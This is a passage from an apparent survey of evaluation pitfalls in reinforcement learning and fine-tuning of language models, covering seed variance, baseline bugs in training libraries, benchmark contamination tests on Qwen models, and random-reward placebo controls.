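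Researchers also cannot safely reuse σ from a similar experiment. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on different sets of 100 counting problems, using three seeds per set. Accuracy on the same 300 test problems had a standard deviation of 0.5 points after training on problems of mixed difficulty and 3.9 points after training on easy ones. With only three seeds per set, this eightfold difference is a rough estimate.

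### Three seeds that undid five conclusions

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe a case in which this check came late. They fine-tuned several large models to reason in Greek, using SFT on worked solutions, and tested them on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, logic and common sense. Accuracy didn't improve. They thought the training data was the problem, so they spent several weeks building five more data sets and compared the results.

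Eventually they retrained one configuration of a Qwen model, changing only the seed. The three runs were:

| Seed | Average score | Logic | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The best and worst scores differed by 7.7 points, more than any effect of data or training recipe that the two researchers had measured. Random sampling of answers can't explain the gap, because the models always chose the most probable token during testing. The gap invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down, including ones about better data selection and a changed training schedule.

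One of those ideas was to keep only the reasoning traces with the best structure. The researchers had predicted that this would raise the score by more than 2 points. A model trained on the 15,607 top-rated traces scored 69.5%, compared with 69.0% for one trained on the same number of traces picked at random and 69.5% for one trained on all 62,562.

In the bad run, with seed 43, the model left out the requested answer line four times in ten, so the drop may be partly the formatting problem from the previous section. On the logic questions, which have three possible answers, changing only the seed cut one model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead. Kirouane and Petrocheilos interpret this as a shift in the model's default guess rather than a loss of reasoning ability. They also suspect that scores across seeds don't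 follow a bell curve, and that roughly one run in three goes wrong. The usual power formula would then be only a rough guide.

With σ at 4.4 points and a stricter requirement of 90% power, the researchers calculate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken 11 runs per recipe, and detecting one of 3.2 points would have taken 40. Both were beyond their budget. Three runs also give only a rough estimate of σ. Its 95% interval goes from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so by Verma's formula, detecting a 5-point difference could take anywhere from 4 to about 480 runs. The experiment does establish that a difference between single runs of this recipe is poor evidence of anything. Showing this took at most two extra training runs, which the researchers advise doing before comparing recipes.

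One difference in accuracy, a 6.9-point gap between training schedules, did reach statistical significance. Although this gap is smaller than the one between the three seeds, the comparison used 15 separately trained models, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. These experiments used SFT on models that activate only part of their network for each token, so the size of the spread may be different for RLVR on ordinary models.

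### DataFlex-RL: eleven data policies and twelve seeds

The largest test of this kind for RLVR, *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), examined whether a model learns better when its training data is chosen more carefully. There is good reason to expect this, because a question the model always or never solves produces no correctness signal in GRPO. Researchers have proposed many ways to focus training on more useful data, but they often change the model, prompt and settings at the same time. *DataFlex-RL* kept those fixed and changed only the data policy.

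The policies are of three types. Selection policies discard some of the sampled answers before the update. Reweighting policies keep every answer but weight some more heavily. Mixture policies change how many future questions come from mathematics, logic and science.

The main experiment started from the base model Qwen2.5-7B. It compared 13 configurations: eight selection and reweighting policies, three adaptive mixtures and two plain controls. Each ran with the same 12 seeds, for 156 training runs in total. Every run used 300 steps, five answers per question and the same pool of 15,000 questions. The overall score covers 12 benchmarks, averaged first within mathematics, logic and science, and then across the three domains.

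Plain GRPO raised the overall score from 42.01% to 49.77%, a gain of 7.76 points with a 95% interval from 7.28 to 8.25. The table shows how much each policy added to its control, in a comparison paired by seed:

| Policy | What it does | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| difffilter | keeps only questions with 2 or 3 right answers out of 5 | +0.08 | −0.67 to 0.82 |
| maxvar | keeps the half of each group whose rewards vary most | −0.58 | −1.39 to 0.23 |
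| gfpo | keeps the 3 answers with the most reward per token | −0.90 | −1.87 to 0.08 |
| topk | keeps the half of the batch with the largest advantages | −0.38 | −1.14 to 0.38 |
| ar | gives improbable tokens less weight | −0.28 | −1.15 to 0.60 |
| per | gives large advantages somewhat more weight | −0.86 | −3.28 to 1.57 |
| softmax | the same with an exponential formula | −0.23 | −1.44 to 0.98 |
| diffband | doubles the weight of answers with middling rewards | −0.02 | −0.61 to 0.57 |
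| reward_gap | asks more questions from the weakest domain | +0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 |
| dump_ucb | favors domains with large advantages or few questions so far | +0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 |
| tscl | favors domains where the reward is changing fastest | +0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 |

Every interval includes zero. The scores of the eight selection and reweighting policies and their control span 0.97 points, about an eighth of the gain from GRPO itself. Seven of the eight policies score below the control.

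In an earlier stage of the project, which used three seeds, topk was in the lead. A team that stopped at that stage could have published it as an improvement, but with all 12 seeds it fell below plain GRPO. The interval for topk implies that its difference from the control has a standard error of about 0.35 points with 12 seeds and 0.7 with three, so a lead of half a point at three seeds is little evidence of an improvement.

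The adaptive mixtures look slightly better than the other policies, but this may be because they are compared with a different control, a separate set of runs called "static". Static draws a third of its questions from each domain and, by the paper's description, so does the main baseline. Yet static averaged 49.00% and the baseline 49.77%, and all three adaptive mixtures scored below the baseline. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is about 0.3 points, so the 0.77-point gap is roughly 2.5 standard errors. The gap could be due to chance or to some difference between the two sets of runs other than the seed. Liang and colleagues note that the two means need not match and compare the mixtures only with static, which is the right choice if conditions did differ. But the gap is larger than any of the gains they were looking for.

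Liang and colleagues warn that their results do not establish that the policies are equally good, and that longer training, other settings or other kinds of policy might still produce gains. But for seven of the eight selection and reweighting policies, the interval's upper limit is a gain of less than 1 point, so a large advantage under this recipe is unlikely. For per, whose results varied much more between seeds, a gain of 1.5 points remains possible.

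The results for other models are less precise but don't favor any policy either. On the base model Llama-3.1-8B, plain GRPO gained 10.25 points. The three selection policies with paired intervals all scored slightly lower than the control, but every interval included zero. The first version of these Llama results was wrong by several points because the evaluation program had silently given zero to mathematics tasks it did not support. With three seeds, difffilter scored 0.8 points lower than the control at 1.5 billion parameters and 1.2 points higher at 14 billion.

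Liang and colleagues also checked how the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking. They scored the same nine models, each trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a different configuration, on two sets of benchmarks. Topk and diffband came first on a set of five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, but gfpo and difffilter came first when all 12 benchmarks were used, including four on logic. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the exact reverse.

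The paper attributes the disagreement mainly to the missing logic tests, and there is some support for this, since Diffband had the highest logic average of the nine and the lowest science average. But two unrelated rankings of nine items could easily have a correlation of −0.33, and each configuration had only three seeds. If the policies hardly differ, their order is mostly luck and should change whenever the benchmarks do. Under either explanation, a method that comes first in a paper that tests only on mathematics may not come first on a broader test.

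### Two bugs in a shared baseline

DataFlex-RL trained its baseline with the same code as the policies it was compared with. When a baseline is trained with different code, a fault in that code can create an apparent gain that running more seeds won't remove. This happened with a group of methods that combine SFT and reinforcement learning.

The standard approach is to run SFT first and then RLVR. Mixed-policy methods combine the two in a single stage. LUFFY places one solution written by DeepSeek-R1 in each group alongside seven of the model's own answers. ReLIFT runs RLVR but switches to SFT for questions the model can't solve. HPT switches to SFT when every attempt at a question fails, and Prefix-RFT has the model complete the beginning of an expert solution. *SRFT* applies both kinds of training at once, weighted by how uncertain the model is, and reports a 9.0% advantage on five mathematics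 benchmarks over models trained with reinforcement learning alone.

Several of these papers reported that mixing beats the standard sequence. In April 2026, a team in Switzerland traced much of the advantage to two bugs in the software used to produce the SFT baselines.

The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that other training programs use to fit large models into limited memory. An SFT update normally works like this:

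1. The software splits a batch of, say, 64 solutions into micro-batches small enough for the graphics card.
2. For each micro-batch it computes a gradient, which specifies how to change every parameter so that those solutions become more probable.
3. It adds up the gradients of all the micro-batches.
4. The optimizer uses the total to change the parameters once.

DeepSpeed can move the optimizer's work to the computer's main processor to save memory on the graphics card. In that mode, a bug silently dropped the intermediate micro-batches, so the model learned from only part of each batch. The bug affected the widely used training programs TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory.

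The other bug was in OpenRLHF and concerned the averaging of the loss, the quantity that SFT minimizes. When several graphics cards share a batch, each token should count equally. OpenRLHF instead averaged the loss over the tokens on each card and then averaged the cards. Suppose one card has solutions with 1,000 tokens in total and another has 9,000. Each card contributes half of the result, so a token on the first card counts nine times as much as a token on the second. The corrected version divides every card's summed loss by the number of tokens on all the cards together. With S_k for the sum on card k, N for the total number of tokens and D for the number of cards, the two versions are

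faulty loss on card k = S_k / (tokens on card k)

corrected loss on card k = D × S_k / N

The factor D cancels the later averaging over the cards.

The Swiss team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT with the faulty software and again with both repairs. The average on the mathematics benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 54.0%, mostly because of the DeepSpeed repair. The team trained each version only once, so seed luck could account for part of the 5.7-point increase. If the standard deviation across seeds is 1 point, the increase is about four standard errors, but if it is 5 points, as in Verma's experiments, the increase is less than one. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the bugs harmed training through a known mechanism and the repairs closed the gap with an SFT model trained in verl, a separately written program. DeepSpeed's developers have since adopted the repair.

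### The corrected sequence against the mixed methods

The team used verl throughout the main comparison. They trained on 46,000 problems with solutions from R1 and then applied 500 steps of RLVR. The out-of-domain score is the average across ARC-Challenge, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | Out of domain |
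|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RLVR | 55.6 | 59.2 |
| SFT, then 500 steps of RLVR | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| SRFT, the best mixed method in mathematics | 53.2 | 62.5 |

The corrected sequence beats SRFT by 3.8 points in mathematics, and SFT alone comes within a point of it. Outside mathematics, SRFT still leads by 2.6 points, though Lyu's findings about answer extraction are a reason for some caution about those scores. On GPQA, which has four choices per question, the SFT model scored 24.6%, no better than guessing, and 50 steps of RLVR raised it to 39.6%. Such a fast recovery could be partly due to formatting, and we don't yet know how SRFT would compare under a fixed extractor.

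The gap is much larger for Llama-3.1-8B. The standard sequence averaged 43.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, while the best mixed method, HPT, averaged 21.5%, probably because Llama begins with little skill in mathematics. During training, LUFFY and ReLIFT earned rewards on at most about 30% of their attempts, while the standard sequence began its RLVR stage at about 60% because SFT had already taught the model to solve many of the problems. But the scores for HPT, SRFT and Prefix-RFT come from their own papers, which used a different chat template. A template can lower a base model's score by more than 20 points, as it did for Qwen, although these models were tested with the template they had trained on.

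Differences in compute complicate the comparison somewhat. The team estimates that SFT followed by 50 steps of RLVR takes 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. By the same formula, the 500-step version takes about 14 × 10¹⁹, twice as many as LUFFY. The 50-step version is therefore the fairer comparison, and it still scores 2.4 points higher than SRFT in mathematics.

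The bugs don't account for every weak baseline in these papers. SRFT trained its SFT model with a learning rate (the size of each update) a tenth of what the other papers used. ReLIFT's exact SFT settings are not public and HPT doesn't describe its own, so the team could only presume that the same bugs affected those two. The correction removes the published evidence that mixed training beats the standard sequence in mathematics, but mixing might still help if it started from a properly trained SFT model, which none of the five papers tried.

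The groups behind the five methods don't seem to have published a reply, and the old baseline is still in use. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) presents another mixed method, with the same starting model and the same 46,000 problems. It reports 44.1% for SFT, 48.2% for the standard sequence and 49.1% for its own method. The Swiss team measured 52.2% for SFT and 57.0% for the standard sequence. Differences in the test setup may explain part of the gap, but the two scores for the standard sequence differ by almost nine points, while MOER's reported lead over its strongest rival is half a point.

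### Rivals without tuning or an equal budget

Even a baseline without bugs can lose because it was poorly tuned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tuning a baseline with at least as much care and computing time as the new method, and warns that many apparent improvements shrink or disappear when researchers do this. Some papers now tune their baselines. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) used three tuning runs for each rival method it reproduced and chose the best settings on separate validation problems, because such methods are sensitive to their settings and vary between runs.

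The number of answers each method trains on can matter as much as the settings. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) examines the common view that SFT makes a model memorize while reinforcement learning makes it generalize, and points to an imbalance in comparisons of the two, where reinforcement learning trained on eight answers per question and SFT on one. Giving SFT as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had seen greatly improved its generalization, and matching the total number of answers made the two perform about equally.

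*Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) reports an even larger imbalance. It examines a reinforcement learning method that trains a model to reason about the next piece of an ordinary text. This method looked better than a well-mixed SFT stage when the researchers tested the models right afterwards, but that test came too early, because both methods were meant to prepare a model for a final RLVR stage. After both models had gone through the same RLVR stage, the SFT model was ahead, and its earlier training had used less than a sixtieth of the computing time.

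A simple RLVR recipe can compete surprisingly well with more elaborate ones. In *JustRL* (2025), a single stage of training with fixed settings raised the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation's score on AIME 2024 from 28% to 58% over 4,000 steps. The paper reports the best results for models of that size, with half the computing time of more elaborate methods. Many of those methods had never been compared with a baseline trained for so long.

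A gap between training methods can remain even when the baseline is carefully tuned. Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a form of SFT in which the model samples many answers to each question and is then trained on the correct ones. He deliberately favored this baseline, trying 27 combinations of training data, learning rate and training length for it but only one published recipe for GRPO. He also registered his main comparisons and the criterion for success before training.

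On the main set of training problems, GRPO reached 77.8% and the rival method 66.9%, compared with 67.3% for the untrained model. GRPO led by 12.0, 10.3 and 10.3 points at the three seeds, and the 95% interval for the average lead was 6.7 to 15.1. GRPO had sampled more answers than its rival in this comparison, but it still led by 8.4 and 9.2 points on two other sets where both methods sampled the same number. Chaudhry then had the rival draw new answers from the improving model in three rounds, which closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. Some of the remaining gap may arise because GRPO draws new answers at each of its 300 steps and also learns from wrong ones. The experiment covers one artificial counting task and one small model, but on that task neither an unlucky seed nor a faulty version of the rival method plausibly explains the lead.

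## Test problems leaked into pretraining data

Even a well-run comparison of two methods for training a model can mislead if the test problems were in its pretraining data. Developers pretrain language models on very large crawls of the web, and MATH-500, the AMC problems and the older AIME papers are online, often with worked solutions. Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems or answers in training data. A contaminated model can get a problem right by recalling the answer, so its score overstates how well it would do on new problems.

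### How a leak can inflate a gain

Leaked test problems can raise the starting model's score as well as the trained model's, so they inflate the gain only if training makes the model recall more answers. If both models recall the same answers, the leak adds nothing to the gain, and it could even shrink the gain by leaving fewer problems to improve on. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 100 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and couldn't solve any of those 100 otherwise. If it produces 40 of the answers before training and 90 afterwards, its score rises by 10 percentage points with no improvement in reasoning.

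*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) measured how much leaked test problems raise scores before and after post-training by leaking them on purpose. The study continued pretraining two versions of four base models, which had 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion tokens each. One version got only clean text. The other also got five copies of the test problems from GSM8K and MBPP (a set of short Python exercises) within the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated versions scored higher at first, but the difference was close to zero after the remaining clean text. The study then post-trained both versions on clean problems, with either SFT or GRPO, and the difference returned. It was above 2 points in all but one case and reached 4 points for the smallest model.

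A gain measured from one of these contaminated starting models would therefore be a few points too large. Most of the differences are too small to be convincing individually, since an unpaired difference on GSM8K has to be about 3.6 points to be significant, and the published intervals leave out variation between training runs. Nearly all the differences are in the same direction, which is better evidence than any one of them.

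After GRPO, the contaminated versions also did better on related tests that the researchers hadn't leaked. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that GRPO helps models develop more general skill from leaked problems. This is doubtful for mathematics, because the related test, GSM-Plus, consists of altered GSM8K problems, so remembering the originals could help.

### Cutting a problem short

Without access to the training data of the Qwen models, outsiders have to look for signs of a leak in how the models behave. Wu and colleagues used a simple test:

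1. Cut each benchmark problem after 40%, 60% or 80% of its length.
2. Give the model the first part as plain text and let it continue, always taking the most probable token.
3. Check whether the continuation reproduces the rest of the problem exactly.
4. Check whether it also contains the right answer to the full problem.

Given the first 40% of one MATH-500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" This matches the benchmark exactly, though nothing in the opening words points to 2²⁴. The model then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B made up a different question, about numbers with fewer than 50 divisors or something similar, and answered that instead.

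With 60% of each problem, the models completed the following percentages exactly:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alibaba released these Qwen models in September 2024, between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed six problems from the 2024 contest and none from the 2025 one. A model is very unlikely to reproduce the last two fifths of an AIME problem word for word by luck, so six completions out of 30 are stronger evidence of leakage than six correct answers would be. Minerva is also older than the models, but they completed hardly any of its problems, so memorization is less likely to explain the Minerva gains in the earlier retest.

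Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly when given only 60% of each problem's text, which is about three quarters of its score with the full text. The instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B kept only about a third of its score, falling from 43.6% to 15.0%. The base version scored 2.4% with the shortened text, but it is a poor control because it scored only 1.6% with the full text in this setup.

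The two AIME contests show the same thing more starkly. These are Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores, averaged over 16 answers per problem:

| Share of the problem shown | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| 80% | 13.8 | 1.7 |
| 60% | 14.6 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 14.2 | 0 |

On AIME 2024, the model kept more than three quarters of its score with 60% of the problem text removed. On AIME 2025, it needed the whole problem, as expected if it had to work out the answer.

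### Completions that are good guesses

A model can sometimes complete a problem it has never seen, if the ending is predictable. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) tested seven instruct and distilled models on the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026. Given the first 60% of each problem, no model completed any of them exactly. Given the first 80%, 8.6% of the completions were exact, because often only a short request such as "Find m+n" was missing. Some of the models may have seen the 2025 problems, but the 2026 contest is newer than all seven models, and 6.2% of the completions for its problems were still exact.

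Some versions of the test also accept near matches, scored by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Accepting near matches makes lucky guesses more common, especially when few words are missing. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Anand counted near matches on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most 8 words missing, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. To remove predictable endings, Anand then kept only the near matches that models from other families mostly failed to produce. After this filtering, the overall rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 22.6% to 11.4%. The rate was 5.8% for the smaller Qwen2.5 instruct model and less than 2% for each of the other five models.

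The exact matches at 60% that Wu and colleagues emphasize hold up well against this check. They may still include some guesses, because MATH-500 problems tend to be shorter than AIME problems, and 36% of the MATH-500 problems have at most 8 words left after the cut. Llama's 3.8% is a rough estimate of how many endings a model can guess. A model that is better at mathematics might guess more, but hardly enough to reach 54.6%.

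### Leaks that the test misses

A low completion rate is much weaker evidence than a high one. Wu and colleagues also tested the newer Qwen3 models, both as base models and after Alibaba's post-training. The percentages of MATH-500 problems completed exactly from the first 60% were:

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.6 | 7.4 |

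Given a fragment of each AIME 2024 problem, the base models completed 17% to 33% of the problems and the post-trained models completed none. Each pair shares the same pretraining, so any problems that leaked into the base model's training data also leaked into the post-trained model's. Post-training may have weakened the model's recall, or it may have taught the model to respond to a fragment instead of continuing it. The two Qwen3 models that Anand tested show almost no sign of leakage, but both were post-trained, so this is weak evidence that the problems did not leak.

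The same problem affects distilled models. DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly. Anand found that the distilled model completed only 2.6%, but it could have kept some of the benefit of the leak without being able to recite the problems.

OLMo 2's training data is public, so it can be checked more directly. Anand searched it for 15 consecutive words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem that was long enough, and found matches for 183 of 346 problems (53%). Fifteen matching words can come from a similar problem, and the share fell to 35% with 25 words. Even so, many of the benchmark problems were probably in the training data, yet *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no sign of memorization when it tested OLMo 2 with shortened problems. In the same test, Qwen3-8B showed the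 same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

### What Alibaba reports about overlap

Alibaba doesn't seem to have answered the audit publicly. Its *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), published the year before the audit, describes a filter that removed training text if it shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test problem and their longest common subsequence was more than 60% of the length. The report lists GSM8K and MATH as examples of the benchmarks used to filter pretraining data. It mentions AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 only for post-training data, so the pretraining data may well have contained problems from them.

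The MATH-500 result is harder to explain, because the filter covered MATH and should have caught word-for-word copies of all but the shortest problems. The filter may have missed copies with different formatting, or it may not have been run on all of the earlier pretraining data.

For the previous generation of models, the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) reports that 31.7% of the MATH test problems overlapped with the training data under a stricter rule that counted any 13 shared tokens. Alibaba considered most of these matches false alarms caused by common expressions, and argued that the overlap had no significant effect on performance. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 52.9% on the full test and 57.6% on the problems without overlap, which implies about 43% on the overlapping ones.

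This is weaker evidence than it looks. A long problem has more chances to share 13 tokens with some other text, and a problem with fewer than 13 tokens can't overlap at all. If longer problems are also harder, models would score lower on the overlapping ones even if the leak helped.

### Reworded problems

Word-for-word filters also leave in problems that differ only slightly from the test. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* gives an example from MATH, where a training problem asks for the remainder when 1 + 2 + … + 10 is divided by 8 and a test problem asks for the remainder when the same sum is divided by 9. A model that has memorized the sum, 55, only has to do the division to solve either one. Alibaba removed this and similar problems, but a filter that relies on shared wording would miss a test problem that had been thoroughly reworded.

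Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for rewrites of test problems. They counted any text that posed the same task as a test problem or supplied its key idea. They found at least one rewrite for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming benchmark. The best standard filter removed only 6.5% of them.

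To measure how reworded test problems affect scores, the researchers fine-tuned models on data in which about 4 examples in 10,000 were rewrites of problems from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores on other MuSR problems rose by 10 to 11 points for Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. The researchers had found no naturally occurring rewrites of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the increase is an estimate of what such a leak could do. They didn't test competition mathematics.

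Exact copies of test problems also still end up in training data. At least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, were in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, though Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error. A leak like this affects the same training whose gain the benchmark is supposed to measure.

### Other detection methods

The most direct way to find leaked test problems is to search the training data, where it is public. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) splits each problem into overlapping 50-character passages, one starting at each word, and calculates the share that appear in the training data. It labels a problem "clean" if that share is below 20% and "dirty" if it is at least 80%.

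Where the data is secret, researchers can use the probabilities that a model assigns to text. A method called CoDeC puts other problems from the same benchmark in front of a test problem and flags it if the model then finds its text less probable. With unfamiliar text, examples in the same style would normally help. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports these shares of flagged MATH problems:

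| Model | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 14.9 |

Pythia's training data is older than the benchmark, so its 14.9% rate must consist of false alarms. The Llama model has a higher rate than the Qwen model, which complicates the claim that Qwen is contaminated and Llama is clean. One possible reason is that CoDeC also reacts to familiarity with MATH's training set, which developers can legitimately use.

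Leaks during reinforcement learning are harder to detect. Existing detectors look for text that training has made more probable, and reinforcement learning doesn't directly raise the probability of a given text (*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, 2025). *LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for changes in the model's internal activations, and reports that this detects leaks better than methods based on the model's output. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten detection methods and found that they generally became less reliable after reinforcement learning, even though scores remained inflated.

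Contamination also affects the largest commercial models. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives contamination as one reason for abandoning that software-repair benchmark, and its section on the problem covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

### Linking a leak to a particular gain

The completion test measures what a model can recite before training, but a gain depends on what training changed. A model that can recite a problem may also be able to solve it. Lower scores on a newer test may also come from harder problems or from researchers' repeated use of the older test while developing their methods.

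Yan and colleagues came closer to showing a link by looking at individual problems. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained with spurious rewards, which are unrelated to correctness, and picked out the problems that only the trained version got right. The trained version was also better at completing these problems from part of their text on MATH-500, but not on LiveMathBench. One would expect this if training had made memorized problems easier to retrieve. However, the researchers treated every problem that changed from wrong to right as leaked, and some of those changes could be due to chance or better formatting.

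Wu and colleagues argue that leaked problems are the main reason spurious rewards raise Qwen's scores. As evidence, they report that such rewards brought no reliable gain in training on freshly generated arithmetic. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well, and concludes that contamination can't be the whole explanation.

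## Training on random or incorrect rewards

Researchers can run a placebo control for RLVR by keeping the questions, the algorithm and the number of steps the same but deciding every reward by a coin toss, so that the rewards carry no information about which answers are right. If the model's score rises by 20 points under this control, a 20-point gain from correct rewards on the same model and benchmark is not evidence that the model learned from being rewarded for right answers.

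*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500. Researchers have since proposed competing explanations, but their experiments are hard to compare because they use different models, tasks and settings.

### Six reward rules on one model

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on competition problems, sampling 16 answers per question. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

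| Rule for a reward of 1 | Gain | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| Agreement with the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| Correct answer, with only one training question | 26.0 | 75.4 |
| Agreement with a wrong answer that the starting model favored | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | 63.2 |

(The essay by Chandak and colleagues used an earlier version of these results, which differ by up to 3 points.)

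Only the random reward carries no information about the correct answer. Rewarding the most common answer gives the model a good deal of information, because that answer is often right. Rewarding incorrect answers may also help, because a wrong label can be close to the right answer and the model has to produce a readable result to match it.

Correct rewards raised the score by 7.7 points more than coin-toss rewards did, a difference of 2.8 standard errors in an unpaired comparison that ignores variation between training runs. The other 21.4 points of the gain need an explanation that doesn't involve correctness. One possible explanation is the low starting score, since the untrained model reaches 72.2% without the chat template, slightly more than the coin-toss run achieved. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post on the same project, describes a meaningless prompt that raised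 the score by 19.4 points without training.

On AIME 2024, rewarding answers by coin toss and rewarding wrong answers each raised the score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other reward rules changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### Other models and other weak rewards

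Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from random and wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, random rewards again helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Random rewards barely helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, as one would expect if much of the base model's gain came from adapting to the template.

Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tried two other surprising methods on ten models. One-example RLVR trains repeatedly on a single question with its correct answer. Test-time reinforcement learning trains on the test questions without their answers and rewards agreement with the model's own majority vote. Both methods consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. This result is weaker than the one for random rewards because the researchers used the same question for every model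 and did little tuning. Their one-example version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% on MATH-500, while the checkpoint released by the method's developers scored 71.2% in the same evaluation.

Confidence-based methods also need no correct answers. They train the model to lower its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible outputs. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?* (a different group from the one that ran the leak audit), compared this with majority-vote and correct rewards on mathematics and on SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles:

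| Model and benchmark | Start | Lower entropy | Majority vote | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 70.8 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.3 | 37.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 21.0 |

Greater confidence can help in mathematics and fail on the puzzles because it raises accuracy only where the model's most common answer is already right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong answers. Training it to always give its most common answer raises its accuracy on that question from 40% to 100%, but would reduce it to zero if that answer were wrong. A model that solves 1.5% of the puzzles gives few right answers for this training to reinforce.

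### How clipping can favor old habits

Random rewards should not push the model in any particular direction, because every answer to a question has the same chance of a positive advantage and the pushes cancel on average. Shao and colleagues also varied the probability of a reward. At zero, all the advantages were zero and nothing changed, but accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at probabilities of 0.1%, 30%, 50% and 70%. At 0.1%, only about one question per training step had any rewarded answer.

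They suspected clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Their software used each batch of answers for eight successive updates, so the model gradually moved away from the version that had written the answers. Let R be a token's current probability divided by its probability in that older version, and let ε be the clipping limit, which they set to 0.2. Then

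- a token in a rewarded answer gets no further push up once R is above 1 + ε;
- a token in a penalized answer gets no further push down once R is below 1 − ε.

With random rewards, the remaining pushes no longer cancel outside these limits. The average push on R is

- +μ if R < 1 − ε,
- 0 if R is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε,
- −μ if R > 1 + ε,

where μ is the probability of a positive advantage times the average size of a positive advantage.

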